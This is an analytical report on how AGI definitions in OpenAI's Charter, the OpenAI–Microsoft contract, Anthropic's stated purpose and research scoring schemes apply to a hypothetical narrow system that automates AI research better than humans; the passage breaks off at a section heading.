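# How legal and contractual definitions of AGI treat narrow but transformative AI systems

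## What AGI, narrow and transformative mean, and the system used as a test

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with broad abilities at or above the human level. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) traces the phrase to a 1997 article on military technology by Mark Gubrud. For years it was mainly researchers' shorthand for a distant goal. Companies have since written AGI into charters and commercial contracts. Legislatures have also defined it, or have regulated the related categories of "general-purpose" models and models trained with a very large amount of computation.

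Documents of this kind rely on triggers, which are conditions that bring a document's consequences into effect. A statute might require a developer to notify a regulator once a model's training passes a stated amount of computation, and a contract might end one partner's licence on the day the other partner builds AGI. Drafters usually choose a condition that somebody can check as a stand-in for what they care about, such as danger or who controls a powerful technology. A stand-in is under-inclusive if it misses cases the document's purpose covers, and over-inclusive if it catches cases outside that purpose.

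Much of this drafting assumes that the AI systems with the largest consequences will also have the widest range of skills. That may prove true, but it does not follow from the meaning of the words.

### Breadth of skill and size of effect

Morris and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, rate AI systems on two scales, performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill. Generality is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a given standard. Stockfish, a chess program, is at the top of the performance scale because it beats every human player, but it has almost no generality because it only plays chess. The 2023 version of ChatGPT could do a wide range of tasks, at roughly the level of an unskilled person or a little better.

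Neither scale measures what a system does to society, and all four combinations of breadth and effect are possible. Stockfish is narrow and has little effect outside chess. The 2023 ChatGPT was broad, but its effects that year fell far short of an industrial revolution. A system that could do most of the world's paid jobs, at about the cost of employing people, would be broad and would transform the economy almost by definition. The best historical example of a narrow technology with enormous effects is nuclear weapons, which have very few uses. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) cites them as a technology that permanently changed warfare and international relations without spreading through the economy as electricity did.

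A broad technology does not necessarily change society at large either. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) note in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that to do so, it must also keep improving, spread through the economy and lead to complementary inventions.

The distinction between "narrow" and "general" is not clear-cut. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, cited in the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026), object to treating generality as an either-or property and propose five levels of it. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a finer scale, scoring each system from 0 to 100%, where 100% means the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Any such measure needs a list of tasks, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the party making a claim about a system usually writes the list and can widen or shrink it afterwards.

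Whether an AI system counts as narrow can depend on how finely its tasks are listed. A manager might call machine-learning research one task, but someone who does it for a living would list forming a hypothesis, reading the literature, writing and debugging code, budgeting computer time, interpreting a noisy result and drafting a paper, and could go on. A system that does all this and nothing else is as narrow as a chess program if research counts as one task, but it performs dozens of distinct tasks if each part is counted separately. Below, a narrow system means one that performs competently in only one field or a small set of tasks, however well it does them. A system that can only do machine-learning research is narrow by this definition, though a court interpreting different wording might well disagree.

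### Transformative AI

The term "transformative AI" came into use to separate effect from breadth. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out the concept for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker deciding how much attention AI risk deserved. His short definition is AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or the industrial revolution. Because that leaves so much to judgement, he added a longer one, which a system can satisfy in any of three ways:

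- It could perform every necessary function of human scientists, unaided, in developing some other technology that people later credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- It could do the work that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide, or more than half of all wages, at a cost similar to that of human workers.
- It is itself the driver, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

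Only the jobs test is about breadth. Karnofsky wanted the wider term because an AI system might lack many human abilities and still have an enormous impact through a few domains in which it outperforms people. One of his examples is a system that reads scientific literature, generates hypotheses and designs experiments to test them.

The science test is hard to use as a legal trigger because it depends on what people "ultimately" credit as the cause of a historical transition, which nobody can know on the day a company switches the system on. Karnofsky was writing for grant-making, where a rough forecast is good enough, but people applying a legal trigger need to be able to tell at the time whether it has been met.

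Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone tried to define the term more exactly. They argue that all transformative change is practically irreversible, meaning that no group could undo it, however motivated, knowledgeable or well resourced. They distinguish three levels by how broad and how extreme the change is. "Narrowly transformative" AI irreversibly changes one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. "Transformative" AI changes most important aspects of life, as electricity did. "Radically transformative" AI also shifts the basic measures of human welfare, on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolutions. Each level is defined by a system's potential, so a system can be classified before its effects are known, though people may disagree about what its potential is.

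The word "narrowly" in this scheme can mislead because it describes the change, not the machine's skills, so a system with a single skill could be radically transformative. The middle level can also mislead because it is weaker than what Karnofsky meant by "transformative". Open Philanthropy later published a short note stressing the "extremely large magnitude" of the effects it had in mind, in contrast to looser talk of a fourth industrial revolution. Below, "transformative" without a qualifier is used in that stronger sense, for effects comparable to those of the industrial revolution, whatever range of skills produces them.

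### A process for automating science

Karnofsky also gives the most developed account of a system that is transformative without being human-like. In a series of posts on forecasting, he described a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", or PASTA, meaning AI that can automate essentially "all of the human activities needed to speed up scientific and technological advancement". In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, he says that he introduced the idea to shed baggage from the debate over AGI, and that "something narrower" than AGI would be enough to make this century the most important in history.

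The argument is that the number of people limits the pace of innovation. Computers already help, but people still have to do some of the steps, and the human population grows slowly. If AI systems do every step, that limit disappears. The systems can copy themselves and run faster, and some of their ideas will be ways to make more and better AI systems, which then produce more ideas.

Karnofsky allows PASTA to be either one system or a collection. He thought a collection was fairly likely, and imagined separate AIs that write papers, criticise blueprints or check results for errors, with "manager" AIs dividing up the work. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also allow for many separate "services" that together cover what a single human-level intelligence would do. The difference hardly matters for forecasting, but it matters a good deal for a legal definition that applies to "a model" or "a system"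 in the singular.

The concept does not specify how much a system must "speed up" progress, so one that automated every research activity and raised the pace by a tenth would meet the definition, though nobody would compare the result to the industrial revolution. It is also uncertain how narrow such a system could be. Karnofsky's sketch of how developers might train one includes generic human abilities, such as learning from textbooks and brainstorming, and a system with those abilities could probably learn a good deal besides science.

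### Why automated AI research is the hard case

PASTA covers all of science. A system that automated only AI research would have even narrower skills, but the argument for large effects may be stronger, because its research would produce better AI.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, quotes the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good reasoned that since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He assumed a machine that excels at every intellectual activity, but his inference uses only its skill at designing machines.

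Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, build that observation into a model. They separate a narrow capability, the ability to find better algorithms for AI, from the broad capabilities that raise economic output. Algorithmic efficiency is, roughly, how little computation it takes to train a model to a given standard. Suppose efficiency rises by 1%. Let *a* be the percentage by which this changes the rate of new improvements directly, since earlier discoveries can make later ones easier or harder. Let *b* be the percentage by which it raises the narrow research capability, and *c* the percentage by which the rate of improvements responds to each 1% of that capability. Progress in efficiency then accelerates on its own, with no additional people or computers, when

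*a* + *b* × *c* > 1.

With invented values of 0.3, 1 and 0.8, the sum is 1.1, and each round of improvement is proportionally faster than the one before. If *c* falls to 0.6, the sum is 0.9 and progress gradually slows. The condition does not include broad capabilities, so a system could be very bad at law, cooking and conversation and still drive the loop. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar result with a different model, in which self-amplifying improvement starts when research capability grows faster than the difficulty of research, rather than at a particular level of intelligence.

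The same model also contains the best reason for doubt. Whether broad capabilities accelerate too depends on how much of each efficiency gain carries over to them, and that share could shrink. AI might improve faster and faster on tasks where a computer can check the answer, while skills that need scarce real-world data lag behind. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration. The claim that a narrow skill will lead to broad effects is therefore a prediction about what the next systems will be able to do, and it could be wrong even if the research system performs exactly as its builders hoped.

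Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, list four frictions that could hold back the loop: diminishing returns, shortages of computing power and data, tasks that resist automation, and steps that take time, such as long training runs. For diminishing returns, they draw on Ho and Whitfill's estimates of *r*, the returns to research effort. If *r* is above 1, the automated workforce grows faster than new ideas become harder to find. The central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else interfered, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. Those are big assumptions, and Chan and colleagues describe the evidence on computing power as mixed. Ord adds that however big each improvement is, the time each cycle of the loop takes limits how explosive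 growth can become. A rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it appears to be strengthening.

For anyone drafting a trigger, the order of events may matter more than their eventual speed. Chan and colleagues think companies may well automate AI research before most other work. The work is digital, success is often easy to measure, the competitive reward is large, and AI companies know their own workflows better than those of other industries. Chan and colleagues also expect companies to use the systems internally first, where outsiders may see nothing. A definition that requires a machine to outperform people "at most economically valuable work", as the OpenAI Charter's does, could still be unmet after something as consequential as the automation of AI research has happened.

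### The test system

This report checks each definition against a hypothetical system with fixed properties. The system does machine-learning research better than the best human researchers but is not competent at anything else. The company that built it uses it only in-house. The system has four versions, one of which works in a different science. They differ in features that legal definitions often refer to, especially the amount of computation used in training.

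Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Each operation is a single arithmetic step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. FLOP per second, by contrast, measures a computer's speed. During training, the computer repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, as it processes a large amount of data split into small pieces called tokens. A common rule of thumb for ordinary language models is six FLOP per parameter per token: two to make a prediction and four to work out the correction. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (7×10^10) × (1.2×10^13), or about 5×10^24 FLOP. Ten thousand chips, each sustaining 4×10^14 FLOP per second, would finish in about two weeks. The same chips would need about two and a half years for 3.1×10^26 FLOP, the largest total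 among the four versions.

| Version | What the company built | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| A | One model with 70 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 12 trillion tokens of code, mathematics and technical text | 5×10^24 FLOP |
| B | A general model, given further specialised training that left it competent only at research | 3×10^26 FLOP, then 10^25 FLOP more |
| C | Ten specialised models joined by software | About 8×10^22 FLOP each, 8×10^23 in all |
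| D | A model that designs molecules and produces no language | 10^24 FLOP |

Version A is narrow and has never had broad skills. It uses about a sixtieth of Version B's training compute.

Version B was a general model for most of its training, and specialised training made up only about 3% of the total. A definition based on how a model was developed will therefore treat it differently from one based on what the model can do now. Version B's loss of breadth is an assumption. Specialised training can erode other skills, but a developer would seldom want to lose them all, and removing them would take deliberate effort.

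Version C's ten components can do research together, but none can do it alone, which makes it hard to decide what to count. Each component took about a sixtieth of Version A's compute, and all ten together took less than a sixth. Whether a regulator would add these amounts together depends on counting rules that differ from law to law.

Version D is as far ahead of human experts in designing molecules as the other versions are in machine learning, but it does not improve AI, so the feedback loop is missing. Any transformation it causes would come through medicine or materials, the route Karnofsky had in mind when he wrote of AI that speeds up one very important area of science while remaining limited elsewhere. It also has no language output, which matters for definitions written with chatbots in mind.

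No company is known to have built any of these. The research agents of 2026 run on general models. In April of that year, Anthropic published a project in which agents powered by its general model, Claude, worked on the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The project measured success by how much of the gap was closed between what the weak supervisor could achieve alone and what the strong model achieves when trained on correct answers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

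The AI Scientist is the other clear example. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that comes up with research ideas, writes the code, runs the experiments, analyses the data and writes the paper. Its developers submitted three of its manuscripts to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, and reviewers accepted one. According to UBC's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research* (2026), it can so far do research only in computer science. The software is narrow, but its narrowness comes from the pipeline built around a general language model. The quality of the papers rises with the capability of that model, according to Scripps AI Enablement's *AI Scientist (Sakana)*.

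This makes Versions A and C less realistic. If better research keeps coming from better general models, a company has little reason to train a specialist from scratch. However, Chan and colleagues observe that AI agents can quickly test whether a change to an AI system helped, whereas feedback in biology is slower and costlier, and that training can push skills with fast feedback furthest ahead of the rest. Version B is closest to current practice, except that the agents of 2026 keep their general skills. Version D resembles AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any scientist and does nothing else, but AlphaFold leaves the rest of the research to people. Versions A, C and D are hypothetical cases for testing the wording of definitions and do not describe a known product.

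## How AI companies define AGI in charters and published frameworks

The best-known company definition of AGI is in OpenAI's Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, which defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI has also used looser wording. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quotes a version of its mission that defines AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", and a description on OpenAI's home page uses "a system that can solve human-level problems". The test system does not meet the mission wording, since excelling in one science does not make it generally smart. It meets the home page wording, but so does a chess program, and that phrase was probably not meant as a test.

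OpenAI reused its Charter's definition of AGI for legal purposes. The wording appears in the first footnote of *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), the company's letter to California's attorney general about its restructuring. The exact wording matters because OpenAI's contract with Microsoft also drew on it.

### What the words require

"Highly autonomous" has no defined scale, but it most naturally means that a system carries work through without a person steering each step. Anthropic's research agents of April 2026 are a difficult case, because people still chose their problem and wrote the scoring rules. Most company researchers also work on problems that somebody else chose, so that much direction should not disqualify a machine. Versions A, B and C probably pass, because a system that had to keep waiting for instructions could not outperform the best researchers.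 Version D is doubtful. It looks more like a very good instrument than an autonomous worker if a chemist has to give it a target and take its molecules to the laboratory.

The plural "systems" helps Version C because it can include a group of models, at least if they work as a unit. It can hardly include every group, because then the world's separate programs for chess, translation and route-planning might one day collectively count as AGI without anyone having connected them.

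"Outperform humans" doesn't specify which humans, or whether cost and speed count as well as quality. An average office worker is much easier to outperform than the best specialist. It also matters whether the humans may use AI, since a lawyer with a good AI assistant is harder to outperform than one without. The test system outperforms humans in its own field on any of these readings, because it beats the best people there.

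Research counts as "economically valuable work" because companies pay large salaries for it, even if the system doing it is kept in-house. It is harder to say what other work counts. OpenAI does not restrict the phrase to work at a computer, so building, nursing and cooking presumably count, and a system with no body would have to outperform humans at a larger share of the remaining work to qualify. Morris and colleagues leave physical tasks out of their framework. They also object that a test of economic value implies that a system must be in use to qualify, although law or custom may prevent people from using a capable system.

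### How far research is from "most"

The test system fails OpenAI's definition because it does not outperform humans at "most" work. OpenAI does not say whether to measure work by jobs, hours, tasks or wages. Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI specifies more than half of jobs or wages, based on work as it stood in 2016. The fixed date matters because automation makes work cheaper, so tasks that machines take over shrink as a share of wages while people move to other tasks. Without a fixed date, the threshold would become harder to reach as a system took over more work.

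Machine-learning research accounts for a small share of US wages. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted fewer than 40,000 computer and information research scientists in 2023, out of about 152 million employees. They earned more than twice the average salary, but only about 0.06% of all wages. That job title leaves out the many people who do machine-learning research as software developers. Including every software developer in the country, most of whom do no research, adds about 1.7 million people and 2.3% of wages.

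The widest boundary would include research and development in every science. The United States spends about 3.5% of its gross domestic product on research and development, and employees' pay is a little over half of gross domestic product. If all research spending went on pay, which is far from true, researchers would receive about 7% of the national pay bill. A system that did all of their work would have to do other work worth six times as much to reach half of the pay bill. The test system does only a small part of this research, in computing for Versions A to C and in chemistry for Version D. The worldwide share is probably lower, because the United States spends more on research, relative to its economy, than most countries do.

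Someone might reply that pay understates research, because a discovery benefits many people who never paid for it. Suppose that a dollar of research pay produces *k* dollars of value and a dollar of any other pay produces one. On the generous figure of 7%, research then accounts for

7*k* / (7*k* + 93)

of all value, which passes one half only when *k* is above 93/7, or about 13. With 2.3% in place of 7%, *k* has to be above 42. A machine that set off an intelligence explosion might be worth that and more. But the argument has then changed from which work the machine does to what its work will cause, and only the first is in OpenAI's definition.

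"Most economically valuable work" could also mean the kinds of work that are most valuable, rather than the majority of all valuable work, and AI research might well rank at the top. But that reading would ordinarily require "the" before "most." A court might consider the argument but would probably reject it.

### Whether a builder of AGI is already AGI

The more serious argument for calling the test system AGI is based on what it could build. A machine that can do AI research could build other machines to draft contracts, keep accounts, and do other work it can't do itself. If it can build a machine for every such task, it can arguably already do the full range of work in the economy.

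However, OpenAI's definition is in the present tense, so a system must already outperform humans to qualify. When the company first switches on Version A, none of its systems outperforms an accountant at accounting. Version A's ability to produce systems that could do so later does not satisfy the definition.

The analogy weakens as new systems become faster to build. Suppose a client asks Version A to draft a contract. It trains a drafting model overnight and in the morning returns a better contract than a lawyer would have written. The client has no reason to care whether the skill existed the day before. Because the definition uses the plural "systems", the new model can count as part of the whole. If Version A could do this cheaply and reliably for most paid work, it would meet the definition. It would also no longer be the test system, because something that can acquire almost any skill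 on request is not competent in only one field.

The indirect reading therefore holds only once the successors exist or the system can produce them on demand. That could take a long time, particularly if the acceleration stays narrow in the way Cunningham and colleagues describe. Physical work would need robots as well as models, and large training runs take time. The argument doesn't apply to Version D, which builds molecules rather than AI.

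OpenAI's leaders seem to distinguish an automated AI researcher from AGI. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) names three main goals for the company, including "an automated AI researcher" and, separately, "a personal AGI" for everyone on Earth. Altman and Pachocki think that by March 2028 AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research alongside its staff, and they expect this to help with the transition to a "post-AGI world". The list doesn't define AGI, and one model might end up serving both goals, but listing them separately would be odd if an automated researcher were AGI by itself.

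### What follows under the Charter

Some of OpenAI's commitments do not depend on whether a system counts as AGI. The company promises not to enable uses of "AI or AGI" that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power. Sole possession of an automated AI researcher is an obvious way to concentrate power, so if OpenAI owned Version A, B or C, this promise would apply from the start. OpenAI also wrote in the Charter that it expected AI to have "broad societal impact before AGI", but the only commitment it attached to that sentence was to strive for leadership in areas related to its mission.

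The Charter's distinctive promise is that OpenAI will stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. It would work out the details in case-by-case agreements, and it gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as an example of a typical trigger.

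A rival does not need to have AGI to meet that condition. It needs a good chance of getting there, and a machine that does AI research better than anyone is a strong reason to expect one. If the pace of progress rose tenfold in a year and a half, as on the estimates that Chan and colleagues use, and did so at a steady exponential rate, the two years in OpenAI's example would contain about thirteen years of progress at the old speed. Anyone who put AGI less than thirteen ordinary years away would then have to call the rival close. **The test system can thus meet the trigger in the Charter while failing the Charter's definition of AGI.**

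The strength of that case depends on the version. The owner of Version B had a general model before the specialised training and may have kept a copy, which would put it nearer to AGI than the owner of Version A. Version C's owner has a working researcher but only very small models to start from. Version D's owner is no closer to AGI than before.

In practice, OpenAI could easily avoid keeping the promise. It decides who counts as value-aligned, and it gave the two-year figure only as an example of what a trigger "might be". The test system's owner uses it only in-house, so OpenAI might not learn of the system until the competition was over.

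Until October 2025, OpenAI also reserved AGI technologies for its nonprofit parent to govern. The restructuring ended that reservation, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), written by legal advocates and a former OpenAI employee who had opposed the company's original plan. Under the old rule, a system like Version A would have stayed with the commercial side, however powerful, because it was not yet AGI.

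### Whether the Charter still stands

In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which keeps the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity and lists five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It does not define AGI or mention the Charter, and it omits the Charter's promise to stop competing with a rival and assist it. The closest statement is a much weaker expectation that OpenAI will at times need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further.

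heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes the change as a move from future AGI towards the economic and political questions that AI already raises. By June, in its public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) described its work as guided by the five principles. But the company has not withdrawn the older document. Not For Private Gain (2026) reported in September that the Charter was still on OpenAI's website with the promise intact, though the company had given little sign of how it now regarded it.

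Two state attorneys general let OpenAI restructure on terms that limit its freedom to drop the Charter. Its commercial arm became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. In the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI agreed that the new corporation would publish the Charter as its description of the principles it will use to carry out its mission. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the use of those principles among the conditions for that state's consent.

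How much this secures is debatable. Not For Private Gain valued the concession but pointed out that the promise to assist a rival would legally bind the corporation only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, the document that creates the company under Delaware law. It is not in the certificate. The California terms require 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change in the corporation's mission, but they have no similar requirement for edits to the Charter. They also identify the Charter by its web address, which could be read to mean either the text as it stood in October 2025 or whatever version OpenAI puts on the page.

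These legal documents do little to define AGI. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes the nonprofit's purpose from its articles of incorporation, "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", with no definition of the term. The new corporation has the same mission. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had removed "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing, which also leaves AGI undefined. The California memorandum uses the term in three places without defining it. A court that needed a definition would probably turn to the Charter, though the memorandum contains a standard clause excluding understandings not written in it.

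A court would not need a definition of AGI for most safety purposes, because the parties to the memorandum wrote "AI and AGI" together where they dealt with risk. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys models, and it can require precautions up to halting the release of "models or AI systems". Those words would cover all four versions if OpenAI had built them. If a system were used only in-house, the committee would have no release to halt, but it could still oversee development and require less drastic precautions.

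The corporation's directors must also consider only the mission when they decide safety and security matters. The mission concerns AGI, but a machine that speeds up AI research affects how AGI arrives and who controls it. The objection that a narrow system falls outside the mission is therefore weak for Versions A to C, though it is stronger for Version D.

### Anthropic's purpose

Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, avoids having to define AGI by leaving the term out of its stated purpose. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) quotes that purpose as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes the company's aim of bringing humanity safely into an era in which "transformative AI" has "tremendous and potentially decisive influence over a broad range of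 human undertakings".

In that phrase, breadth describes the AI's influence, not its skills. A narrow research system with wide effects fits it, and all four versions are "advanced AI" in any ordinary sense. Automated research is also close to what the company says it is building towards. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the core business plan as AI that improves AI.

The inclusive wording doesn't require any particular action when such a system appears. The board must consider the corporate purpose, but it also has to weigh that purpose against other interests. Experts told Ortutay that Anthropic's arrangements give it wide leeway in measuring whether it benefits society. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, thought the real test would come when the public benefit became costly. OpenAI's promise about rivals, by contrast, describes an event and an action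 to follow it. Anthropic's firmer triggers are in its safety policy, which sets a separate threshold for accelerated AI research.

### Grades and scores

Corporate texts refer to AGI or advanced AI without giving a way to measure it, and executives can do the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that OpenAI's president gave no definition or test when he said in September 2026 that he personally thought AGI was here. Researchers have proposed measures, but a result on either of the two described below has no legal consequence.

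Morris and colleagues grade AI performance on six levels. Level 0 is no AI, and Level 1, "Emerging", is about equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better. "Competent" means at least as good as the median skilled adult, "Expert" reaches the 90th percentile, and "Virtuoso" reaches the 99th. At Level 5, "Superhuman", a system outperforms everyone. They apply these levels separately to narrow AI, which handles a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and general AI, which handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

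All four versions rate as Superhuman in the narrow column, but none reaches Emerging in the general column. Research might involve dozens of tasks, but it still counts as narrow because the definition allows a clearly bounded "set of tasks". Version B's origin as a general system doesn't affect its rating, because Morris and colleagues grade what a system can do, not how it came about.

This describes the test system accurately, and two columns are better than a single yes or no. But AlphaFold and Stockfish are also Superhuman Narrow. A contract or law triggered at that grade would have taken effect years ago because of a chess program, and one triggered anywhere in the general column would miss the automation of AI research.

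*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al.) takes its list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a standard account of human intelligence built on a century of psychological testing. It divides cognition into ten abilities worth 10 points each. GPT-4 scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored in the high fifties. Versions A to C are hypothetical and can't be tested, so their scores below are rough guesses based on their descriptions.

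| Ability | Points out of 10 | Reason for the guess |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 2–3 | Good science, almost no history or culture |
| Reading and writing | 5–8 | Fluent in technical prose |
| Mathematics | 8–10 | Research depends on it |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 5–8 | Strong on induction, weak on other people's thoughts |
| Working memory | 2–4 | Text only |
| Long-term memory storage | 0–5 | Unclear whether it keeps learning after training |
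| Long-term memory retrieval | 4–8 | Many ideas, with some risk of invented facts |
| Visual processing | 0–3 | Charts at most |
| Auditory processing | 0 | No hearing |
| Speed | 3–6 | Quick with text, absent elsewhere |
| Total | 29–55 | |

The system's total score falls between those of GPT-4 and GPT-5, well short of 100%. Because the weights are equal, the score does not depend on what the system is for. It loses 10 points for being unable to hear, as many as it would lose for knowing no mathematics, though only the lack of mathematics would stop it from doing research. Version D, which has no language, would score close to zero even if it cured several diseases.

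The range is also wide because research draws on many general abilities. A system that reads the literature, reasons about unfamiliar results and writes papers also scores points on tests unrelated to machine learning. If any of the guesses are too low, it is probably because a system that good at research would be hard to keep as narrow as the test system is supposed to be.

Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the score to capture everything that matters about an AI system. They use a separate term, "Recursive AI", for AI that can do all of AI research and development without human input and so create much more advanced systems. Versions A, B and C could qualify as Recursive AI with a score of 29% or 55%, provided that they don't need people to choose their problems.

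## AGI clauses in commercial contracts

The Charter attaches few enforceable consequences to AGI, but OpenAI's contract with Microsoft attached expensive ones. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and more than $13 billion in total by October 2025, according to Fortune (2025). In return it received, among other things, a licence to use OpenAI's technology in products such as its Copilot assistant. Under the licence, some or all of Microsoft's rights would end if OpenAI built AGI.

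The Decoder describes the clause's original aim as keeping potentially world-changing technology from ending up solely with one profit-driven company. Versions A to C of the test system are technology of that kind, but the clause left any system that fell short of the AGI definition within Microsoft's licence, however powerful it was. Under a safety law, by contrast, a system that meets the definition brings new duties.

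### What Microsoft would have lost

Published accounts differ on how much Microsoft stood to lose. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology as becoming void, while Outlook Business' *Microsoft Talks Deeper Tech Collaboration as OpenAI Eyes Google, Oracle Backing* mentions only rights to new technology. The second account fits better with OpenAI's 2019 announcement, quoted by Willison, that it planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", since such a licence would naturally still cover the older models after AGI arrived.

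If OpenAI had declared Version A to be AGI, and the clause ended only Microsoft's rights to new technology, Microsoft would have lost Version A and later models but kept the models already running in Copilot. If the clause ended all of Microsoft's rights, Microsoft would have had to rebuild Copilot on another company's models.

Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried about a premature declaration, according to Fortune. OpenAI had a motive to make one, since it would free the company from a partner with a claim on its technology. Microsoft could presumably have argued in court that the declaration was a pretext, because American courts generally expect a party with this kind of discretion to use it in good faith.

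That argument would have been strong against a declaration about the test system, because research makes up far less than "most" work. The outcome would have been much harder to predict with a broader system.

### The 2019 definition

The 2019 contract was confidential until 2026, when it became an exhibit in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its leaders. A short item in The Verge, *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, quotes the contract's definition: "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work".

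This definition matches the Charter's, except that it has "a system" where the Charter has "systems". Version C can still count as one system because software joins its ten models into a working whole. The singular matters more for the systems that an automated researcher might build. If Version A trained one model to draft contracts, another to keep accounts and a few hundred more for other jobs, the collection might meet the Charter's definition. Under the contract, Microsoft could have argued that these were several hundred systems, none of which outperformed humans at most work. OpenAI would then have had to show that they operated together as one.

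None of the four versions meets the 2019 definition or the Charter's on the day the company switches it on, because none does "most" work. Microsoft would therefore have kept whatever rights it had to pre-AGI technology, and that technology would have included a machine that could do AI research better than any human.

In its April 2025 answer to Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI (2025) described AGI more loosely, as "artificial intelligence with the ability to outperform humans", without saying at what. The test system would meet that description. But an introductory sentence in a court filing would be unlikely to change a definition that OpenAI and Microsoft had negotiated.

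### Sufficient AGI and the profit test

When Microsoft invested another $10 billion in 2023, it and OpenAI added a test for "sufficient AGI" to the clause. According to The Decoder, Microsoft's exclusive rights would end if OpenAI's board determined that the company's AI could generate the maximum profits its investors were entitled to. The Information had reported the test in December 2024 and put those profits at about $100 billion.

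OpenAI and Microsoft measured AGI in profits because of how OpenAI then paid its investors. Each investor could receive profits up to a fixed cap, and anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit. A system that could earn enough to reach every cap would also earn enough to pay Microsoft its full agreed share. This is quite a sensible way to decide when an investor has received its due, but it has very little to do with what the system can do. Apple already earns roughly $100 billion a year without AGI, mostly from phones.

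The total does not have to come from one year, and none of the published descriptions sets a deadline. An ordinary chatbot business making $5 billion a year would get there in twenty years. A narrow system could do it too. Suppose Version D designs five successful drugs and each brings in $2 billion of profit a year for ten years:

5 × $2 billion × 10 = $100 billion.

These figures are invented, but the best-selling drugs have earned far more. Version D would satisfy the profit test even though it could not read a sentence.

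The outcome for Version A is less clear because its owner keeps it in-house and nobody pays to use it. If OpenAI spent $20 billion a year on running models for customers, and Version A found a way to halve that cost, profit would rise by $10 billion a year, or $100 billion over a decade. One accountant might compare the company's results with and without Version A and credit it with the full amount. Another might attribute all of the profit to the products that customers bought, and none to Version A.

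The wording quoted by Willison helps OpenAI in two ways. It uses the plural "systems", so Version A and the products it improves could count together. It also refers to systems that "have the ability" to generate the profits, which suggests that OpenAI need not have earned them yet. The board could then have relied on a forecast of what Version A would earn if OpenAI sold it. But the most likely buyers would be rival AI companies, which could use it to help them overtake OpenAI. A sensible owner would therefore keep such a valuable system in-house and not sell it to them.

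Outlook Business describes a stricter trigger, $100 billion "in cumulative investor profits", which seems to mean profits already earned. Under that version, an internal system would not meet the trigger until its improvements had produced those profits through other products. *OpenAI, Microsoft, and the $100 billion AGI question* (2024) called the sum a tall order for a company with no path to profitability in sight.

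### Whether the profit test replaced the older one

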